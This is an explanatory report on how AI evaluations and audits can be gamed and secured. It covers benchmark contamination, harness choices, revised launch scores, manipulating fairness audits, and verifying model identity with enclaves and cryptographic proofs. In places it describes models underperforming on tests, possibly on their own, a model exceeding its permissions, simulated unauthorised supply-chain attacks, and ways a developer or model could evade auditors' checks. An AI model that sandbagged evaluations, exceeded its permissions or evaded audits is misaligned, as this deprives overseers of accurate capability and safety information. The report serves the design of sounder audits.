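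OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer usefully measured programming ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and judged that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

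That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. A model that wrote correct solutions but had never seen the answers might therefore not score much above 84 percent, although some of its solutions would still pass the faulty tests. A much higher score could mean that a model had memorised what the tests checked for. OpenAI competes on such benchmarks and has an interest in which ones the industry uses, but it was also criticising a test that it had used to advertise its own models.

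The companies' published scores were also hard to compare. OpenAI tested several models on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic moved from 489 tasks to all 500 and changed how many attempts it averaged. Neither these differences nor contamination proves that anyone was trying to raise a score.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes puzzle tests for AI, reports the best scores only on puzzles it has not published. But to test a commercial model, it must send those puzzles to the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain them. This depends on developers keeping their word, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some puzzles may leak anyway. It also compares scores on public and unpublished puzzles. About once a year it releases a new version of the test with new puzzles, which reduces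 the damage if a developer has kept the old ones.

### Changing the test conditions

A model takes a test through a *harness*, the software that passes it each question, controls what it can remember and gives it any tools. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's latest test, the model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them. In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness made its models look much worse than they were.

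The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

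When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested the model both ways on its unpublished games. The results below come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness, the same for every developer | Harness using OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
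| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best result with OpenAI's features also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did better with those features than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort.

Neither score is false. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, which is why ARC Prize made it so simple. The other harness shows what Astra can do with features that OpenAI uses in its products. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these features are documented and open to any software developer, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything. Other companies can also build harnesses that raise other models' scores. Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

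A widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9 percent, achieved with a different harness, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness. The fair comparison would have used Astra's score on the standard harness, 62.7 percent. The Next Web admitted making this mistake in its coverage.

ARC Prize began reporting both results, with labels, within about five weeks of OpenAI's complaint, so OpenAI may have influenced how the benchmark measures its models. If so, it did this openly and with a reasonable argument, and readers got more information. ARC Prize is less consistent about spending. Its policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run it lists cost more than $17,000. Evaluators need to apply spending limits consistently, because a larger budget may give a developer's model an advantage.

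### Limiting the time and switching filters

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that the model version, its settings and the harness are typically all still changing in the final days before a launch. An evaluator who finishes early has tested a different model from the one customers get, but waiting for the final version may leave only a few days for testing. A short test covers fewer tasks and leaves less time to learn how to get good work out of the model. A tight schedule is weak evidence of the developer's intentions, because it may only reflect a fixed launch date.

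A score can also depend on whether the developer's safeguards were on. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results mentions the missing safeguards only for Sol. OpenAI may have tested both models without safeguards, in which case the improvement comes from Astra itself, but if Astra's safeguards were on, they could explain some of the improvement.

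### Deciding what to publish, and when

OpenAI published Astra's launch page on 3 September 2026, withdrew it soon afterwards and republished it with different scores. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally told Fortune that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason was unrelated to the scores. Forlini compared archived copies of the page.

| Published figure | First copy | Later on 3 September | 4 September |
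|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's rate of invented facts | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of invented facts | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on the same problems | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a hacking test | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

OpenAI said that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, the harness and the run, and that its corrected scores gave the best estimate of how the models people could use would perform. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered whether the company was rerunning tests until it got better numbers. They also complained that the accompanying technical document gave barely any details about the test for invented facts, not even the number of questions. Chen was not surprised by late changes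 but wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revise a score.

The changes do not look like a consistent effort to favour Astra, because two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up and OpenAI soon reversed the change to Astra's rate of invented facts. But the page carried no notice that the figures had changed. Someone reading it on the evening of 3 September would have seen a rate of invented facts for Astra that was half what OpenAI claimed the next day.

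An advance copy for journalists gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI's public page gave 99.99 percent. ARC Prize's table suggests a likely explanation, since it lists 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort. OpenAI's page discloses that it reports the highest score at any effort setting, so the company may have replaced one run with a better one. This is a small version of the selection at Chatbot Arena. If a model were equally good at six effort settings, the best of its six scores would still be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average.

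ARC Prize tries to prevent developers from controlling publication. It accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, and its staff recuse themselves from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. It publishes its results within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors cannot impose a longer delay. However, the policy sets no deadline for a model that the developer never releases, so in principle a company could have several versions tested and release only the best. ARC Prize discourages this by refusing to act as a tool for developing models.

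### When a developer wants a low score

In all these cases the developer stood to gain from a high score, but on tests for dangerous abilities, developers often gain from a low one. If a test finds that a model can break into computer networks, the developer may have to spend time and money on safeguards, restrict access or delay the launch.

The same methods can lower a score. A developer with 27 equally good versions could submit the lowest-scoring one and expect a result about two standard errors too low. It could also have the evaluator use a poor harness. Astra scored from 17.5 to 99.9 percent on the same games, depending on settings that any user could choose. *Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, even if no one has tampered with the model. Developers can also train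 a model to underperform, or the model may do so on its own when it recognises a test.

OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3 shows how easily weak elicitation could go unnoticed. OpenAI's staff investigated because Sol's score was puzzlingly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. They say this was not the first time an outside tester had used a generic harness that discarded the model's reasoning. If an evaluator made the same mistake in a test of hacking ability, the developer would have much less reason to investigate a low score, and the evaluator might not know anything was missing.

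A high score on ExploitBench may attract customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software, but it also suggests that the model could help attackers. OpenAI considered going back to the lower score for Sol because the higher one came from a reasoning level the company does not sell. Using the lower score is reasonable for customers comparing products, but someone judging the danger would want the higher score too, because it shows what the model can do for OpenAI's own staff or for anyone who steals the weights.

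The lack of comparable public cases of suppressed scores is weak evidence that developers don't suppress them. A model's ordinary users lose nothing when it is more dangerous than its evaluation suggested, so they have little reason to look for suppressed scores.

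## How many altered answers does it take to pass, and can the auditor hide the questions?

To pass a black-box audit, a company may need to change only a few answers. Researchers have calculated this number for fairness audits, which check whether a classifier treats two groups of people alike. Most of this work covers classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, because altered answers are then easy to count. Hiding the auditor's questions makes cheating riskier, but by less than the main theorem on the subject suggests.

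### Counting the alterations

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, and an auditor sends it 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The classifier approves 120 of the 200 men (60 percent) and 50 of the 200 women (25 percent). The *gap* is the difference between these two rates, which is 0.35. The bank passes if the gap is at most 0.25, the threshold the auditor has set.

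The bank can change some answers before it returns them, while its customers still get the original decisions. Changing one woman's answer from no to yes raises the women's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. The bank needs to cut the gap by 0.10 to pass, so it changes 20 answers.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, prove the general rule. The company must alter at least

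m = (d − t) × n_min

answers, rounded up, where d is the true gap, t is the threshold and n_min is the size of the smaller group. The smaller group matters because a single answer moves its rate the most. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, the bank could pass by altering four answers.

An auditor can try to catch this with *verification queries*, questions whose true answers it already knows. If the company alters one of them, the auditor notices. With k verification queries among n questions, the chance of catching the company is

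1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the company fails to recognise a verification query. A company that recognises one simply answers it truthfully.

Suppose the auditor has five verification queries and q is 0.8. Each query has a 4 percent chance of exposing the bank (0.8 × 20/400), and together they have about an 18 percent chance. The auditor would need 74 queries for a 95 percent chance.

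The formula assumes that the company is as likely to alter a verification query as any other question. An auditor can improve its odds by choosing verification queries that the company would gain by altering. The bank gains only by changing a man's yes to a no or a woman's no to a yes, so only 270 of the 400 applications are worth altering. If the auditor takes all five verification queries from those 270, its chance of catching the bank rises to about 26 percent.

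### Where the known answers come from

For a verification query, the auditor needs the answer that the classifier gives ordinary customers, which may differ from the correct one. Unaltered classifiers also make mistakes, so an incorrect answer doesn't prove that the company altered it. Godinot and colleagues suggest either paying people to label the questions or putting them to the company's public service. The second method is closer to what the auditor needs, but the company may log these queries and could look for the same questions in the audit.

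*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows why the auditor needs a second source. An auditor that sees only the answers the company supplies for the audit cannot detect any manipulation that brings those answers within the threshold, because the altered answers can look just like those of a fair classifier, however many questions the auditor asks.

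The second source can be imperfect. In one example, a recruitment company's audit interface has a field for gender, while its public form accepts only a CV. The auditor guesses gender from the first name and is right 94.2 percent of the time for French names. Some answers from the two sources will disagree even if the company is honest, so the auditor accuses the company only if there are more disagreements than wrong guesses would explain.

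In a test on census data, a simulated company used a classifier that predicted high incomes for women far less often than for men. To look fair, the company had to change about 32 percent of the classifier's negative answers for women. An auditor who used 127 of 750 queries for cross-checking caught the company 70 percent of the time. Using about 340 for cross-checking caught it practically every time, but left fewer queries for measuring the gap between women and men.

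The auditor must work out the normal rate of disagreement without the company's help, because a company that can persuade the auditor to expect many innocent mismatches can hide altered answers among them. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor from its other users, or it could give the same false answers through both channels.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues cite Meta's Ad Library in Japan as an example of why a company shouldn't know which answers an auditor will look at. Their protocol uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading one entry in a database without its owner learning which entry it was. In the bank example, it would work like this:

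1. The auditor and the bank agree on a *candidate set* of 2,000 applications, with equal numbers of men and women.
2. The bank runs its classifier on all 2,000 and puts the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the table, so that the auditor can detect any later change.
3. The auditor secretly picks 400 applications at random. To read an answer, it sends the bank an encrypted list of numbers, with a one in the position it wants and zeros everywhere else.
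4. The bank multiplies its table by this list without decrypting it. The zeros cancel the unwanted entries, so the result contains the right answer in encrypted form.
5. The auditor decrypts the result, checks it against the fingerprint and calculates the gap from the 400 answers. It includes its verification queries among them.

The calculations for each query took about a millisecond with a 128-kilobyte table, which holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds with an eight-gigabyte table. The company doesn't have to change its classifier, but has to run it on five times as many applications as the auditor will read.

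The bank can still alter answers in step 2, but it no longer knows which 400 will count. If it lowers the gap in the full table to exactly 0.25, the gap in the auditor's random sample could come out slightly higher or lower. A bank that wants to be confident of passing has to overshoot. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by altering

(d − t + γ) × N_min

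answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set and γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min) is a safety margin for the luck of the draw. For a 95 percent chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and γ comes to about 0.21. The bank would then alter 310 of the 2,000 answers, and five verification queries would catch it about 48 percent of the time, up from 18 percent.

### How much protection hiding gives

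The theorem shows that 310 alterations are enough, but not that the bank needs that many. Godinot and colleagues state the theorem correctly, but elsewhere they write that the protocol forces a deceptive company to make many more changes, and they calculate the company's chance of being caught from the larger number. A tighter version in their appendix accounts for the auditor reading a fifth of the table and lowers the number to 288.

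A bank willing to take more risk needs to alter far fewer answers. By altering 100, it would bring the gap in the full table down to 0.25 and pass about half the time. That is 5% of the answers, the same share as 20 out of 400, so the verification queries would catch the bank no more often than before.

Even a cautious bank doesn't need to follow the theorem, because the safety margin allows for worse luck than the bank is likely to have. The third row of the table instead uses a normal distribution to estimate the sampling error. The last column treats passing and avoiding detection as independent.

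| The bank's approach | Altered answers | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that five verification queries catch it | Chance of passing uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known | 20 of 400 | Certain | 18% | 82% |
| Questions hidden, even odds accepted | 100 of 2,000 | About 50% | 18% | 41% |
| Questions hidden, 95% sought | 175 of 2,000 | About 95% | 30% | 66% |
| Questions hidden, theorem followed | 310 of 2,000 | Almost certain | 48% | 52% |

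Hiding the questions helps, but less than the jump from 18 to 48 percent suggests. It lowers a dishonest bank's best chance of passing uncaught from 82 percent to about two thirds, and with only five verification queries the bank would probably still succeed.

A bigger candidate set would barely change this. With 20,000 applications, the theorem's number would rise to about 3,100, but detection depends on the share of answers altered, which would stay the same. The increase in detection comes entirely from the safety margin, which shrinks as the auditor reads more answers because a larger sample is less subject to luck. An auditor who measures the gap more precisely therefore gives the bank less reason to overshoot, and has to rely more on verification queries.

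### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to classifiers trained on three datasets: records of credit card clients and whether they defaulted, records of American defendants and whether they reoffended (COMPAS), and Twitter posts labelled for hate speech (HateDay). For each classifier, they measured the real gap, set the threshold at half of it and calculated how many answers the company would have to alter. They also calculated the chances of detection, rather than having anyone try to cheat.

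The table gives their results for 50 verification queries. The auditor reads half of the candidate set in every case.

| Dataset and groups compared | Alterations, questions known | Alterations, questions hidden | Caught, questions known | Caught, questions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
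| Credit cards, age | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

HateDay is the weak case. The smaller language group made up only about 8 percent of the posts and the gap between the groups was 0.008, so a company could hide half of the gap by altering seven of the 18,225 answers. Fifty verification queries would almost certainly miss those seven, whether or not the auditor hid its questions. But the changes would conceal less than half a percentage point of difference between the groups. The result is more worrying for audits in which a few answers matter a lot.

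Godinot and colleagues say that hiding the questions often roughly doubles detection, but this follows largely from their assumption that the company would then remove the whole gap. In the ordinary audit it removed only half. They made this assumption because the theorem's safety margin was larger than the threshold, so not even a gap of zero would satisfy the theorem. They mention that the margin exceeded the threshold in some configurations, but their figures imply that it did in all seven. Removing twice as much of the gap takes twice the share of altered answers, which roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is low.

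A company would rarely need to go that far. For COMPAS and race, a normal approximation suggests that about 95 alterations would give it the 80 percent chance of passing that Godinot and colleagues assumed, even at the approval rates that make sampling error largest. Fifty verification queries would catch the company about 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent in the ordinary audit and the 90 percent Godinot and colleagues report.

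### A company that knows what the auditor expects

An auditor without verification queries might still find the answers suspicious, because it may know roughly how accurate a good loan classifier is or have a public dataset to compare them with. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor expects.

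In their argument, the auditor has a set of classifiers it considers plausible, and some of them are fair. If none were, the auditor could declare the company unfair without asking any questions. A company that knows the set can pick a fair classifier from it and answer the audit as that classifier would. The company then looks both fair and honest, however it treats its customers. A public dataset doesn't prevent this, because the company can check its false answers against the dataset before sending them.

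To prevent this, the auditor can collect its own labelled examples, keep them private, and reject answers that contain more errors than a competent classifier would make. The company then has to guess the error limit, and its best approach is to change as few answers as possible while still looking fair. Software for this already exists, because developers use the same methods to make unfair classifiers fairer.

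Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried four of these methods on census records and photographs of celebrities. Companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups. The auditor's limit was the error rate of the best classifier the researchers had trained for the task, and the audits used between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, the unfairness a company could hide shrank to zero as the number of examples grew. In the other three cases, companies could always hide some unfairness.

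Smiles are easy to recognise, so good classifiers make few mistakes and altered answers stand out. Predicting who has a job is much harder. An auditor must allow for many honest errors on that task, and the company can hide altered answers among them. More data helps the auditor count the errors but doesn't show which ones are deliberate.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer every question truthfully and replace the classifier later. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a guarantee against this, called *manipulation-proofness*. It assumes that the new classifier must give the same answers to the auditor's questions as the old one, since the auditor could ask them again. An audit is manipulation-proof if every classifier that meets this condition has nearly the same gap.

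Flexible classifiers make the guarantee very hard to achieve. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a classifier that can learn any pattern of answers over a finite set of possible questions. An answer to one question then says nothing about the others. The gaps of two classifiers that agree on everything the auditor asked can differ by as much as

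2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible questions that the auditor asked. A gap can run from −1 to 1, so 2 is the largest possible difference. An auditor who asks a tenth of the questions in each group only reduces it to 1.8. To guarantee that the gap could move by no more than 0.1, it would have to ask 95 percent of them.

So no choice of questions can beat a random sample for such a classifier. This is a worst case, because a bank that approved every man and rejected every woman outside the audited sample would soon lose money and attract attention. The experiments are more relevant to a bank that needs to stay profitable. On three small datasets, choosing the settings that left the most room for a later change usually lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. But the most accurate settings generally left little room, so an honest company would tend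 to choose a classifier that is easier to audit. The researchers concluded that regulators need more than black-box access.

Asking new questions later would expose some replacements if the company answers them honestly. The company could also use a cryptographic commitment to the model itself to prove that it still runs the same model. The fingerprint in the hidden-question protocol fixes only a table of answers, which a company could fill using a model that no customer ever uses.

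There has been some progress on auditors who choose each question based on earlier answers. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a company that follows the auditor's running estimate of the gap and starts altering answers to conceal it. Their method can still measure the gap with some extra questions, but its guarantee holds only if the chance of altering each part of a response stays below one half.

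### From yes-or-no classifiers to language models

The same counting works for any test that marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a developer must restrict a model that solves more than 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and the model can solve 60. Ten deliberate failures are enough to avoid the restriction. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) applies a similar count to model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using results on 14,042 questions. One model's lead of Δ correct answers over another is certain to survive only if at most ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 results are replaced, because each replacement can take a point from the leader and give one to its rival. Replacing 50 results could therefore turn a lead of 100 into a tie.

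Verification queries are harder to use with language models because the same model may answer the same question differently each time, so a single unexpected answer proves little. Suppose a model normally solves each of an auditor's five tasks 95 percent of the time. An honest developer's model would still fail at least one of them in about 23 percent of audits. The auditor would therefore need more queries, repeating each task many times and comparing success rates, as with the imperfect second source.

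The auditor may also have no way to get the model's true answers. Before a launch, there is no public version of the model to compare with. After the launch, the public version's safeguards may hide the abilities the auditor wants to measure. The auditor therefore has the fewest known answers for dangerous abilities, where a developer has the most reason to want a low score.

Published verification questions also lose their value. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) deals with a related fraud, in which a company sells access to one language model but secretly runs a cheaper one. It considers a seller that recognises known audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. In the detection formula, q would be close to zero, and adding more published questions would hardly help. Fresh questions that resemble ordinary use are a better choice, because a seller that could imitate the genuine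 model on any question would in effect be running it.

Hiding the questions suits short tests with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice exams, because the developer can run the model on thousands of questions in advance and store the results. The method works poorly for a conversation in which each question depends on the last reply, or for a programming task that takes hours and lets the model use tools. The developer would also see every candidate question. An evaluator that has spent years writing 400 secret questions would have to write another 1,600 and show all 2,000 to the company it is testing, which could train its next model on them.

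Godinot and colleagues describe a stronger alternative, in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions without seeing any of them. The auditor could then ask anything without first agreeing on a candidate set. But the calculations are slow even for ordinary neural networks, which often have to be modified to run on encrypted data, and large language models need far more computation.

Neither approach helps if the developer uses a deliberately weakened model for every question, or if the model itself holds back during tests. It would then make no difference which 400 answers the auditor read. The auditor could detect this only by comparing the answers with the model's performance in ordinary use.

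## How can an auditor know which model was tested?

In a black-box test, a developer can switch models without the auditor noticing, and an honest developer can mix up two versions by mistake. To rule out both, the auditor has to show that the result came from one particular set of weights and that the product customers use runs on those same weights.

Identifying the model starts with a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string or to recover a file from its string. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint and keep the weights secret.

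A fingerprint alone doesn't prove which model answered a question, because a developer could publish the fingerprint of one model and answer with another. The auditor can rule out a switch with special hardware or a mathematical proof, or look for signs of one in the answers.

### A test inside secure hardware

An *enclave* is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware uses a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign an *attestation*, a statement of which code the enclave ran and which data it used. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete audit designed around enclaves.

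1. The developer loads the weights into an enclave, which publishes their fingerprint in a signed statement. This is the developer's commitment. If the model is too large for the test hardware, the enclave also makes a compressed copy and links the two fingerprints.
2. The auditor writes the test and agrees it with a regulator. The developer doesn't see it.
3. A second enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. Its attestation includes the software's fingerprint, so both sides can check what will happen to their data before they send any.
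4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score. The hardware signs a statement that binds together the fingerprint of the model, the fingerprint of the test and the score. The statement goes into a public log.
6. After the launch, the product also runs in an enclave, which takes the fingerprint of the model and refuses to run it if the log has a different one. Each reply to a customer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the reply, the model and the audit score.

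The encryption hides every candidate question from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Private information retrieval hides only which questions count, and the developer still sees all the candidates.

The fingerprint of the enclave's software is of little use unless people know what that software does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get an identical fingerprint. One honest person can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Each side also gives the enclave a fresh random number to include in its statement, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.

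### Cost and trust

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs large models. The table gives speed and price in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Hardware | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
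|---|---|---|
| Enclave on four ordinary processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four ordinary cores without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent but doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. In total, running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times in their summary, but that compares the GPU with ordinary cores outside an enclave.

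Newer GPUs support enclaves themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar model on one such GPU, Nvidia's H100, with and without the enclave. With one request at a time, the enclave cut output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, a 15 percent loss. With 64 requests at once, the loss was 3 percent.

Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to four bits per weight. It scored 51.4 percent on the MMLU exam, while a less compressed version that ran on the GPU and could take in longer texts scored 58.9 percent. The enclave can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally capable. On a test of dangerous abilities, a compressed copy could make the original look safer than it is.

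Everyone involved must trust the hardware's manufacturer. If its secret keys leaked, someone could use them to sign false attestations. Researchers have also found ways to read or disturb an enclave's data. Some require physical access to the machine, so the risk is greater if the audited developer runs the data centre. An attestation includes the software and firmware versions, so an auditor can reject versions with known faults, but not those with unreported faults.

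The parties could run the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to compromise every machine to fool an auditor who insists on matching results. But every machine would hold the model weights and the test questions, so a single compromised machine could leak both.

### A pilot with a commercial model

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early attempt, made in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined is a non-profit that writes privacy software. The partners tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

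On 27 August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using questions that MLCommons had held in reserve and never put to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Google could not see the questions or the replies, and that the testers could not see the weights.

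Each side may also want to hide some of its code, but hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting hidden code use only approved operations that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two arrays of numbers. AVERI went ahead knowing that nobody outside Google could check all of Gemini's code, because rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering work.

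Google also supplied the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users from the cloud company as long as that company and the chip maker don't collude, but in this pilot the cloud company was also the audited party. The arrangement protects well against Google's staff accidentally training a model on the questions, but less well against deliberate deception. Many of the paper's authors work at Google, and they acknowledge both the unchecked code and Google's role in verification.

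The published procedure also has no step that compares the tested weights with the model Google serves to customers. The pilot showed that a company can run a test without seeing the questions, but it left out the last step of Schnabl and colleagues' design, which links the test result to the deployed model.

Developers would keep some influence even with that step. Both sides must approve the code before it runs, so the developer can refuse a test it dislikes. Whoever rents the enclave can also switch it off. A public log of every enclave that starts would at least show when a test began but never produced a result.

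Larger models will be harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one GPU, but leading models need many, and Trask and colleagues leave clusters of enclaves to future work. They estimate the slowdown from using an enclave at under 5 percent, a figure they took from an Nvidia article rather than measuring it themselves. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power.

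NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and expects them to inform voluntary standards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to run commercial models in secure hardware. But it also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems.

Enclaves might help contain a model during a hacking test. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model altered its own test software, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. But in the design they describe, the enclave fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so it might miss later changes to a running program. Evaluators will still need ordinary containment. The British institute, now known as UK AISI, published an update on the security of its own tests in October 2026, three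 days after reporting that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes its use for proving claims about a private model. In an audit, the fingerprint c, the question q and the answer a would be public, and the weights W would stay secret. The developer proves that it knows some W for which

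hash(W) = c and model(W, q) = a

A developer that answered with a different model could not produce a valid proof without breaking the underlying mathematics or finding a flaw in the proof software.

To build such a proof, the developer's software turns the calculation into polynomial equations. A false calculation leads to a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the auditor tests one point chosen at random from 10⁷⁰, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most one in 10⁶¹, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the calculation.

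*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to training. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on those data produced those weights. It can later prove that its answers to an auditor's questions about the data or weights are correct. In one audit, checking whether any training image resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. An auditor could look for leaked test questions in the same way, but would have to show the developer the questions first.

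The models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. The most expensive audit, which required training the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change, cost $8,456. The method reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the training data.

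Language models are much larger, but proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). That estimate assumes a separate full pass through the model for every token, although one pass can cover a whole finished answer. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which works out at about 13 minutes for the same answer.

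Sable, a newer system, needs only 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it ran on a faster chip. It doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a rival system that does, takes 0.56 trillionths of a second on a larger model, counting only the parameters the model uses for each token.

At FlashProve's rate, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about a minute of GPU time to prove a 1,000-token answer. Ten thousand such answers would take about six and a half days on one GPU, which a large developer could easily afford. Proving a single million-token programming task would take more than 15 hours at that rate, and probably much longer in practice, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens and some of the work grows faster than the length of the text.

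How long a proof takes depends heavily on the software and the chip. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a 16-token text for the largest version of GPT-2 tested took nearly nine minutes on ordinary processors. Some proof systems replace parts of the model's calculation with approximations, so the proof may cover a slightly different model from the one customers use.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a random sample of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and applied this method to a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run. The check would almost certainly catch a developer that swapped in a completely different model. But if the developer altered just one of 80 layers and the auditor checked eight, the check would miss the change nine times in ten. If the auditor drew fresh layers for each of 50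 questions, the check would miss it in about one in 200 audits.

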